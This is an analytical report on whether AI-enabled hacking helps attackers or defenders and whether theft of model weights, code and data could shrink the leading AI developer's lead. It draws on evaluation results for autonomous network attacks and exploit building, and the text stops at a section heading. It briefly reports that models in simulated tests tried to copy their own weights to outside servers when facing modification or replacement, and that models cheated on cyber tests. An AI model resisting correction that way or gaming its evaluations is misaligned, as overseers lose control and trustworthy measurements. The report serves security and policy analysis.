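# AI-enabled cyber theft and the lead in the AI race: who gains, attackers or defenders, and does the frontrunner's lead shrink?

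## What is the offence-defence balance, and what does a leader in AI have that can be stolen?

Cyber theft is the copying of data from someone else's computers without permission. It is decades old, but it now matters to the competition in artificial intelligence (AI) for two reasons. First, AI systems have become good at reading and writing program code, which is much of the work of breaking into a network or guarding one. Second, the companies that build the best AI systems keep a large part of their advantage in files, which a thief can copy.

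The AI race is mainly between the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the top of its capability index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average. So the "leader" in this debate is usually an American developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the suspected thief is usually Chinese. The same reasoning applies to any two rivals, including two companies in one city.

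### Models, chips and break-ins

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that applies them. In training, the model repeatedly guesses what comes next in a passage of text, and a computer adjusts the weights slightly after each guess to make the next one better. This continues over trillions of words. Developers then refine the model using worked examples, human ratings and practice tasks, a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they work out an answer.

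Running a finished model, called inference, also takes computing power, so a thief with a perfect copy of the weights still needs chips to run it on. Analysts often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak operations per second by the H100's.

Most leading developers keep their weights secret and sell access to their models over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so nobody needs to steal them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is one of the largest, with 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

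All large programs contain flaws, and some let an outsider do things the owner never intended, such as read a protected file. Once the software's maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a correction, called a patch. A zero-day is a flaw that those who could fix it do not yet know about, so no patch exists. Zero-days are valuable, but intruders often don't need one, because a known flaw may still be unpatched on the machine they are attacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government finding that only 32 per cent of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Intruders may also get in with a stolen password. Once inside, they move from machine to machine until they reach the data they want, then copy it and send it out. Sending the data out is called exfiltration, and the theft fails without it.

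### A ratio of costs

The offence-defence balance began as an idea about land war. Critics had complained that scholars could neither agree on what it meant nor measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) replied in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces holding it.

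The ratio also applies to networks. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on security and a thief needs $2 million to get past it. The ratio is 0.2, which favours the thief. If the company spent the same budget better, so that the thief needed $50 million, the ratio would be 5, which would favour the company.

If AI halves costs on both sides, the thief needs $1 million and the company can buy its old level of protection for $5 million, so the ratio stays the same. The company may end up safer than before if it keeps spending $10 million, but if it cuts its spending to $5 million, twice as many people may be able to afford the attempt. Murphy and Stone worry about complacent firms, which they call "trailing-edge organizations". These firms have relied on not being worth the cost of an attack, and cheaper attacks remove that protection even if the best-defended companies keep up with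 attackers.

Unlike an army that takes a province in a land war, a thief who copies a file leaves the owner with the original. The owner loses only exclusive possession of the file and may not notice the theft for months, if ever.

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that the balance exists only for particular operations, with particular goals, between particular adversaries. Many policymakers instead assume that cyberspace favours the attacker in general. Slayton measures the balance as the attacker's benefit minus the attacker's cost, relative to the defender's benefit minus the defender's cost, because each side weighs cost against the value of success.

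The test case was Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017), a policy brief on the same research, estimates that the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the programme back by less than three months. Most of the attackers' spending went on intelligence, because they had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges, and engineers tend to carry such knowledge in their heads. Yet both sides valued the nuclear programme so highly that the costs hardly mattered. A state that values AI leadership as highly might spend more to steal a model than any criminal would.

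This is less reassuring for an AI company than it might seem. Slayton's best evidence for the defence concerns physical damage, whereas stealing a file is purely an information goal, and Slayton accepts in the brief that breaking into information systems is easy and fairly cheap. The brief also describes attackers and defenders racing to find flaws scattered at random through a system. The larger and more complex the system, the more likely the attacker is to find a flaw that the defender has missed. Slayton's remedy is good management. Defenders have full access to their own machines and can scan and patch them continually, and Slayton judges that most failures of defence up to 2017 were failures of management.

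So the balance can differ between an AI company and its contractors. The company's model weights may be as well protected as any in the industry, while a small contractor that prepares its training data has two people looking after security. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of weights from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, enough to stop the top operations of the most capable states. The balance is different at each level.

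### What counts as a lead

For this debate, a lead is best measured as the time a rival will take to reach the frontrunner's current capability. People also measure leads in benchmark scores (results on standard tests) and in computing power, and the three measures can give different results.

The same facts can show an AI developer's lead growing or shrinking, depending on how the lead is measured. Suppose a leader and its rival each gain one point a month on some test, and the rival is 6 points behind, which is a lead of six months. A year later, the whole field is gaining two points a month and the rival is 8 points behind. The lead has grown by a third in points but shrunk to four months in time. Meanwhile, the leader has gone from 100,000 chips to 400,000 and the rival from 50,000 to 100,000, so the leader's advantage in computing power has doubled from 2:1 to 4:1.

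In real data too, a gap in points doesn't convert to a fixed number of months, because models arrive in jumps. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. It compared those 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the index's average pace since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take nearly seven months.

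Chinese language models have been catching up with American ones in performance, but spending on computing power has remained lopsided. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that in May 2023 the top American model had more than 1,300 points on Arena, which measures how models perform relative to one another, while the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. By March 2026 the difference had shrunk. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI together. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's shortage of AI chips to become more acute because demand is growing so fast. Whether the hardware gap is narrowing also depends on what is measured. Epoch AI projects that between 2026 and 2028 Nvidia's advantage over the Chinese chipmaker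 Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory will fall from 73-fold to 11-fold, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory will rise from nearly threefold to ninefold.

Two ways of measuring the gap are also easy to confuse. Most published gaps are backward-looking and measure how long ago the leader was where the rival is now, whereas the definition above is forward-looking and measures how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current position. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated both in the week of Kimi K3's release. On the backward measure, Kimi K3 trailed the American frontier by about a month and a half on an index weighted towards everyday coding and agent tasks, and by about five months on Epoch's broader index. On the forward measure, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about eleven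 months after its announcement in April 2026, if existing trends held. That estimate relies on a converted score and a straight-line extrapolation, so it could easily be wrong by several months. The forward measure is still the relevant one for theft, because a thief hopes to save the time that catching up would otherwise take.

Release dates also hide part of any lead. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it. An intruder inside the company's network could start studying such a model before its announcement, sooner than a rival who relies on released products.

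### What there is to steal

Weights are more clearly defined than the other assets and are the easiest to measure. A developer typically stores each weight in one or two bytes, so a model as large as Kimi K3 takes up between 2.8 and 5.6 terabytes and fits on a single large hard drive.

| Asset | What it is | Where it sits | How large it is | What it gives a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training | On the machines that train and run the model, and in backups | Terabytes for the largest models | The finished model, ready to run or to train further, provided the rival has the chips |
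| Source code and algorithmic insights | The programs that train and run models, and the know-how behind them, including what failed | Code stores, experiment records, internal messages, employees' memories | Small; one insight may fit in a sentence | A cheaper or faster way to build its own models, including later ones |
| Training data | Collected text, images and code, plus expert-written examples and practice tasks | Storage clusters, and the systems of outside suppliers | Terabytes of text, and far more with images and video | Relief from collecting, cleaning and commissioning the data; no use without the power to train |
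| Model outputs | The answers a model gives | With every customer who receives them, and in the developer's logs | As large as the rival cares to collect | Examples for distillation, which passes on some of the model's abilities |

The assets differ most in how long they stay valuable. Weights are most valuable on the day of the theft and lose value with each new model the leader builds. An insight about how to train models well can stay useful for years, unless others discover it independently or the field moves on. The developer sells outputs, so a rival can gather them through ordinary accounts without a break-in, though perhaps against the terms of service.

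Much of a leader's advantage is missing from the table because hackers can't steal it, including data centres, power supplies and contracts for next year's chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the related point that American export controls on chips struggle to stop any single training run and do more to constrain a country's AI industry as a whole. Similarly, a thief who stole a model's weights would have one excellent model but too few chips to serve it widely or train its successor.

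### Four links

The claim that AI-enabled theft will erode the frontrunner's lead is really a chain of four claims, and any of them can fail.

1. AI makes theft easier than protection. Scholars disagree about this. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage from the literature and nine for a defender's. *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, comes down on the side of defence.

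2. Theft then happens. Somebody has to want the asset enough to run the risk, and a rival may have easier options, such as published research, open-weight models or the leader's former employees. Woodward and Rogoyski recall an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, to the effect that AI developers had "no moat", meaning nothing that would durably keep competitors out. If that is right, there is less reason to steal.

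3. The thief can use what is taken. Weights need chips, and code needs people who understand it. The Stuxnet planners ran into a version of this problem when the knowledge they wanted was not on any computer.

4. The lead shrinks and stays smaller. A stolen model closes the gap on the day it arrives. If the thief can run it but learns nothing from it, the leader's next releases open the gap again. For a lasting effect the thief has to steal repeatedly, or turn the loot into faster progress of its own.

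A chain of claims like this is less likely to hold than it seems. If each of the four claims had a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 per cent. They are not independent, because cheap theft is more likely to be repeated, and repeated theft can keep the lead smaller. The conclusion also doesn't need all four claims. A bribed employee with a hard drive can steal without AI, so theft could reduce a lead even if AI helped defenders more than attackers.

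## Why might AI favour attackers, and why might it favour defenders?

If AI halves the cost of both attack and defence, each side can do twice as much on the same budget. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that increasing both attack and defence tends to help the attacker while the amounts are small and the defender once they are large, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

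A wall along half a border does little good because attackers can go around it, so building the second half adds far more protection than building the first. In software, the gaps are the flaws the defender has missed. When neither side searches much, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds, but when both search very thoroughly, the defender has already found nearly everything the attacker finds.

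### A hundred flaws

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The attacker can expect to hold A × (N − D)/N zero-days, the number of flaws it has found multiplied by the share of all flaws the defender has missed.

Suppose the system has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them. The attacker can use the flaws it finds that the defender has missed, which number 100p(1 − p) on average. At p = 0.1, the attacker finds ten flaws, the defender has probably found one of those ten, and nine remain usable. The last column of the table assumes instead that the defender leaves 30 per cent of the flaws it finds unpatched.

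| Share each side finds (p) | Flaws the attacker finds | Usable if the defender patches all it finds | Usable if 30% of the defender's finds stay unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | 33 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 30 |

If the defender patches every flaw it finds, the attacker can use the most flaws when each side finds half of them (p = 0.5). Beyond that point, better search tools for both sides help the defender. That benefit nearly disappears if the defender leaves 30 per cent of its finds unpatched. At p = 0.9, the defender then finds 90 of 100 flaws but closes only 63, and the attacker can use about 33 of the 37 still open. That is more than the attacker could use at any value of p with perfect patching. If the defender left half its finds unpatched, the attacker's total would keep rising until p = 1.

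The 30 per cent figure is invented, but patches do take time to reach users. Murphy and Stone point out that writing the patch is seldom the problem. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that makers met its 90-day deadline for fixing 96.9 per cent of the flaws it found. The delay comes afterwards, when thousands of organisations have to install the patch. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. In the same year the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw and patched its systems within days, but missed one old web application. Two months later intruders got in through that application, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans.

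### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the two sides search equally well and independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that all flaws are equally easy to find and equally useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also assumes independent searches and a fixed number of flaws, along with discoveries that rise in proportion to effort. They report that the basic pattern holds if the two sides find more of the same flaws, or if flaws get harder to find as the search goes on.

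The balance between attackers and defenders could depend heavily on how many of the same flaws they find. If both sides found the same flaws, a defender who patched promptly would leave the attacker nothing to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools' finds might overlap more than those of human searchers, which would help defenders. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, worry that because AI output is partly random, two searches of the same program may turn up different flaws, and the defender may fix one set while the attacker uses another. It is also unknown whether strong models find everything that weaker ones find. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, notes that weaker human researchers sometimes spot flaws that stronger ones miss.

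The chance of a break-in also depends on how many flaws the attacker needs. At p = 0.99 the attacker has one usable flaw on average, and the chance of having at least one is about 63 per cent. If the intrusion needs four flaws, the number of zero-days Stuxnet used, the chance of having enough drops to about 2 per cent. Thorough searching therefore helps a defender far more when the intruder has to get through several barriers.

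The assumption that software has a fixed stock of flaws is the one most at odds with practice. Companies add features, suppliers change their code, and even repairs can introduce new flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) treats repair as a queue. The backlog stays under control only if findings that need action arrive, on average, more slowly than staff can deal with them. Faster discovery first brings a surge of findings, as AI uncovers flaws that have built up over years. After that, the rate of findings depends on how quickly the company creates new flaws.

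Faghani simulated networks of 260 systems in which AI made discovery up to ten times faster. With discovery eight times faster in a network built around a few hubs, doubling repair capacity brought the risk score to 0.66, while dividing the network into compartments brought it to 0.83. This seems inconsistent with the paper's summary, according to which compartments can do more than faster repair in such networks. Faghani chose the settings rather than measuring them in real companies, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the numbers.

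If new flaws keep appearing, defenders are no longer assured of an eventual advantage. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), speeding up everything fourfold, including the arrival of flaws, leaves the long-run number of open flaws unchanged, while giving AI to attackers alone raises it sharply. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) sets a stricter condition: the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. Garfinkel and Dafoe had similarly thought that the long run would decisively favour defenders if tools could find most of a system's flaws faster than new ones appeared.

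Most software probably started on the attacker's side of the curve. The best study available to Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that a flaw one party finds is rarely found by another, which is what a low p would produce, and Withers describes most modern software as "dense" with vulnerabilities. If so, AI helps attackers first, and defenders benefit only after passing the middle of the curve.

### The case for attackers

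Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the cost of running the best models could favour attackers. Older security software cost almost nothing to run once a company had bought it, so a defender could use it everywhere. With the strongest AI models, users pay for every answer and get better results the longer the model runs. If a thorough AI search costs $10,000 per program, a company that runs 1,000 programs would spend $10 million to search them all. An attacker could spend $100,000 on just one of those programs and search it ten times as deeply for a hundredth of the company's total cost.

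Withers reports that the price of any given level of AI ability had dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020. But an attacker willing to pay for the newest model can stay ahead of a defender who waits for it to become cheap. This argument is weaker for software that many organisations share, because one good search for flaws by its maker can protect every customer who installs the patch.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation by a body that advises the US government on science, compares how much time AI can save attackers and defenders. AI can greatly shorten several stages of an attack: studying the target, finding flaws, writing the code that exploits them, and deceiving staff. Much defensive work is harder to shorten, because someone has to check whether an alarm is real, coordinate several teams and make sure that a patch won't break anything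 important.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack and a repair each take 30 days without AI. AI can do 25 days of the work in the attack ten times faster, but only 5 days of the work in the repair. With AI, the attack takes 7.5 days and the repair 25.5. Even though both sides have the same AI, the attacker now has 18 days to exploit the flaw before it is fixed.

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so its release can start them working on an attack. According to Withers, attackers used to need days or weeks to turn a patch into a working attack. Murphy and Stone report that one of them exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a model from 2024), published descriptions of the flaws and the history of the code. Each day's delay in installing a patch is therefore riskier than it used to be.

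Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools. If an AI agent fails to break into one company, its operator can run it again or try another. But a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a payment system causes the kind of damage it was meant to prevent. Guo and colleagues add that missing even one intrusion may be just as harmful. Defenders therefore keep people involved in decisions, and lose some of AI's speed as a result.

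All of this most endangers the companies Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge, which have relied on not being worth an attacker's time. Attacks used to be limited by a shortage of people with the skills to carry them out, so many weak targets were left alone. AI replaces some of that skilled labour and helps beginners learn. It may also remove clues that investigators use to identify culprits, such as reused code and working hours, so more people may risk an attack. Even a large company that knows its weaknesses can be slow to fix them. Years before the Equifax break-in, an internal audit had listed eight failings in the company's patching, and the company had not acted on the recommendations.

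Withers also expects AI to take over the planning of sophisticated operations, which has taken months of preparation and thousands of hours of work. An agent that could make its own decisions inside a network would be harder to catch, because defenders often find intruders by spotting the instructions sent to them from outside, and it would need fewer of these. This would help a saboteur more than a thief, who would still have to get the data out of the network.

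Withers explains that these dangers get more space than the defenders' advantages because they would matter so much, not necessarily because the evidence for them is stronger. Withers judges that, up to 2025, AI had on balance helped defenders.

### The case for defenders

Defenders can read their own source code, while outsiders often have only the finished program, which is harder to analyse. That advantage is shrinking. Guo and colleagues expect AI to get better at reconstructing source code from finished programs, and anyone can already read the open-source components that many companies use.

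Attackers find it harder to match a defender's knowledge of the whole system. A defender can list every machine, see which settings are on and check who has access to what. The National Academies expect AI to turn occasional security reviews into continuous checking, which works better the more of the system the defender can see. They think this could give defenders a structural advantage in the long run, although attackers are likely to gain first. Murphy and Stone think an automatic inventory could have found the application that Equifax forgot.

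Defenders may also get new models first, if developers restrict early access. Suppose a new model raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 in the hundred-flaw example. Before either side has the model, the attacker can use 25 flaws. If both sides get it on the same day, the defender has patched only the 50 flaws it already knew about, and the attacker can use 45 of the remaining 50. If the defender gets the model early enough to find and patch 90 flaws, the attacker can use five during the head start and nine after getting the model. The head start helps most on release day, and it helps only defenders who patch during it.

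Defenders can also reduce the number of flaws in their software. Some programming languages prevent whole classes of memory error, and researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggest using AI to rewrite large bodies of code more securely. If a rewrite cut the hundred flaws to twenty, every result in the table would fall by four-fifths. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. It has been too laborious for most software. Guo and colleagues note that the proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took tens of person-years. AI could greatly reduce that work, but somebody still has to define exactly what "secure" means for the program, which Withers considers a very hard problem.

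Finally, AI can watch a network around the clock. An intruder may avoid notice for a while, but stealing files requires searching for them, collecting them and sending them out, and each step leaves traces. Murphy and Stone expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage here eventually. But on a network with ten million events a day, even a detector that is wrong only once in ten thousand events raises a thousand false alarms daily. Letting the AI act on its alarms saves staff time, but Withers warns that an attacker could then trigger it deliberately to lock out legitimate staff.

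### An AI developer is an unusual target

A leading AI developer has most of the defender's advantages. Unlike Equifax, it can hire good security staff, knows that it is a target, and can change its systems quickly. It also has its best model before anyone else does, and can use it to search its own code in the weeks before release. Withers's point about running costs matters less to a company with so much computing power, though any chips it uses to check code are unavailable for training its next model.

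But much of the software a developer depends on belongs to other companies or people, so even if its model finds a flaw, the developer may have to wait for the supplier to fix it. In 2014 a flaw called Heartbleed was found in OpenSSL, a library that many products use to encrypt internet traffic. The repair was simple, but Murphy and Stone describe customers waiting weeks while the makers of firewalls and industrial controls rebuilt and tested their products, and getting no repair at all if the maker had gone out of business.

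A developer also changes its own systems every day. Suppose its programmers add ten flaws a week and the developer takes two weeks, on average, to find and fix each one. About twenty flaws are then open at any time. If AI doubles the pace of programming but the code has as many flaws per line as before, the developer must find and fix each flaw in an average of one week to stay at twenty.

The likely attackers are also much stronger than those most companies face. A state can spend years on one target and keep trying after many failures. Withers notes that Anthropic had acknowledged that its systems were not yet hardened against determined attacks by advanced states, and reads this as a sign of openness rather than of worse security than its competitors'. The danger grows as models get better at hacking, because they become more valuable to steal and a thief who obtains one also gets the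 tool that the developer has been using to check its own defences.

The formula also leaves out people. An employee with access to a file can copy it without exploiting a software flaw, and an outsider can get it by deceiving or bribing that employee. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks based on deception to later work, and it isn't obvious that their pattern applies, because a company can't permanently fix its staff's vulnerability to deception. Many employees at a large AI developer need access to valuable code or models. The developer can limit what each of them can reach and watch for unusual copying, but tight limits slow down the research that keeps it ahead. Withers counts the models themselves as possible insiders. In simulated tests, most leading models sometimes tried to copy their own weights to an outside server when the scenario indicated that they were about to be modified or replaced.

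## What do tests and real intrusions show?

In March 2026, no public AI model could take over a simulated company network from start to finish. By December, two OpenAI models did so in every completed run, on a network with stronger defences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built both networks.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI calls the easier network The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the machines to controlling all of them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

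Woodward and Rogoyski recount the early results, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March. The best public model completed more than half of the attack, nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. The May results below come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the December results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and press accounts of it.

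| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best public model | The Last Ones | None |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
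| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to rank models precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would finish three or fewer of its ten runs about 27 per cent of the time, and six or more about 26 per cent of the time. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the December results. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were 75 per cent, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time.

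Zero Energy is also a harder test because AISI gave it stronger security controls and planted no route through it. The models had to find weaknesses themselves. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

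Some of the result comes from the test conditions. Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work. Safeguards matter less to an attacker who can do without the best model, because anyone can strip them from an open-weight one. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts in July, and its successor matches Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three better-defended networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

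An agent that costs $50 a run and succeeds once in ten runs still costs only $500, on average, for each network it takes over. In a real company, though, each failed run might alert somebody.

The biggest gap between these tests and real life is that neither network had a security team watching it. On The Last Ones, AISI also did not penalise models for actions that would have set off alarms. The NCSC observed in March that AI attackers tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. They may not have become much quieter since. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, gives GPT-6 Astra an average success rate of 59 per cent on long, multi-stage attacks, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required evading detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51 per cent. Those tasks belong to a set of only 22, so a few unusual tasks could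 have hidden an improvement.

AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can do, measured in the time a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that the length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower pace multiplies the length by almost three and the faster pace by almost six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI can't tell by how much, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and the two models solved nearly all of them.

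Scores like these can be too low or too high. AISI capped how much text a model could read and write during a run, and on The Last Ones the models were still improving when they hit the cap, so an attacker who could pay for more text would do better. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber skill. A model that cheats can pass without carrying out the attack the test was meant to measure.

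### Turning a flaw into an attack

A flaw is useful only to an intruder who can build a working attack from it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could do this with 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser) and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, an agent received the source code, a description and an input that triggered the flaw. It had two hours to turn this into an attack that ran unauthorised code on the target and retrieved a secret. Other AI agents then checked whether the attack had used the assigned flaw.

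With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful cases with the defences on. One of these defences shuffles where a program keeps things in memory, so that an attacker can't predict where they are.

| Model and setting | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux core | Total |
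|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, defences off | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| Mythos Preview, defences on | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5, defences off | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.5, defences on | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |

The defences stopped 71 per cent of Mythos Preview's attacks and more than 80 per cent of GPT-5.5's. Most up-to-date systems have these defences, so the totals with them switched on are a better guide to what an attacker could have done in the spring of 2026. Those totals still understate what a patient attacker could have done, because each agent had only one attempt. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per flaw with the defences off, its number of successes was still rising at the end.

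The results also bear on whether two AI systems find the same things, which affects how much a defender gains from searching first. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both succeeded on 91 of the 898 flaws. If their successes had been spread at random, they would have shared about 21. Many of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, however, which would make that estimate too low. Among the roughly 380 flaws that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, exploited, chance would have produced about 50 shared successes. The overlap is still well above that, as Garfinkel and Dafoe had guessed it might be for automated tools. But a defender who relied on Mythos Preview to learn which flaws were dangerous would have missed 29 of the 120 that GPT-5.5 could exploit.

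Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in another 69 cases, and GPT-5.5 in another 90, by using a flaw other than the assigned one. Often the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby while examining the assigned one. In some cases it may have used an old flaw described in its training data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives later ExploitGym scores of 42.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 30.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Mythos Preview's 157 successes amount to 17.5 per cent, but the rise to 42.4 per cent overstates the progress because OpenAI tested its two models with no time limit. Scores depend heavily on test conditions. GPT-5.5 scored 13 per cent in the original study and about 26 per cent in the June figures given in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

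Models may also have read about old flaws during training. On ExploitBench, a similar test, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI then built a version using 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026, and Astra scored 39 per cent. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because some of the new flaws may not allow a full attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 per cent on the new version, or 11.5 per cent with a looser limit on the number of turns, so Astra was much better even on flaws it was unlikely to have read about. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

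Irregular tested the models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra completed 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 34. One of the zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found, in a widely used database program, would let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it and read its data. This is closer to the theft of AI secrets than most test results are, because AI companies also keep data on servers that run other people's software. Neither model completed any challenge that Irregular had graded as Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

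OpenAI describes the model's reach differently, placing GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model meets that level if it can build working zero-day attacks on many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a single broad goal. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests the model ran its own code in hardened browsers and gained higher privileges on hardened operating systems. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened". A browser with every standard defence switched on is still only one layer of a well-protected company's security. The difference matters for a leading AI developer, because a thief would probably have to get through several such layers and past the people watching them.

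### Defenders under test

The main public contests of AI defence predate these results. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American military's research agency, DARPA, ended in August 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair planted flaws in large programs without human help. Together, the finalists found 77 per cent of the flaws and patched 61 per cent.

In the earlier example of a program with a hundred flaws, a defender with that record would find 77, patch 61 and leave 39 open. An attacker with equally good tools, searching independently, would find 77 per cent of those 39, or about 30. If the attacker instead found exactly the same flaws as the defender, it could use the 16 that the defender had not patched. Either way, patching more of the flaws it finds would help the defender more than finding a few extra flaws and leaving them open.

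DARPA's contest also stopped at writing the patch, so it did not test the slower work of installing it. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that installation is now the immediate problem, because models are finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between AI attackers and AI defenders on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

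Defenders clearly did better than attackers only if any patch counts as a success. Of the 46 defending agents, 25 (54.3 per cent) patched at least one flaw, while 13 of the 46 attacking agents (28.3 per cent) got into the other machine. But a patch is little use if the service goes down. Only 11 defenders (23.9 per cent) patched a flaw and kept their service running throughout, and only 7 (15.2 per cent) did both and kept the attacker out. Under either stricter definition, the difference between attack and defence was small enough that it could be due to chance.

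Under the strictest definition, the defender must do three things to succeed, while the attacker need only do one. A company that cared only about keeping intruders out would instead count the machines that were not breached, which were 33 of 46, or 72 per cent. These stayed safe mostly because the attacker failed, rather than because the defender had done everything right. The defenders also began with full control of their machines, while the attackers had only a network address. The matches used a model from May 2025 and lasted a quarter of an hour, so they are weak evidence about a state that can spend months on one target. The finding more likely to last is that a defending agent can easily do harm while it repairs things.

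### The campaign of 2025

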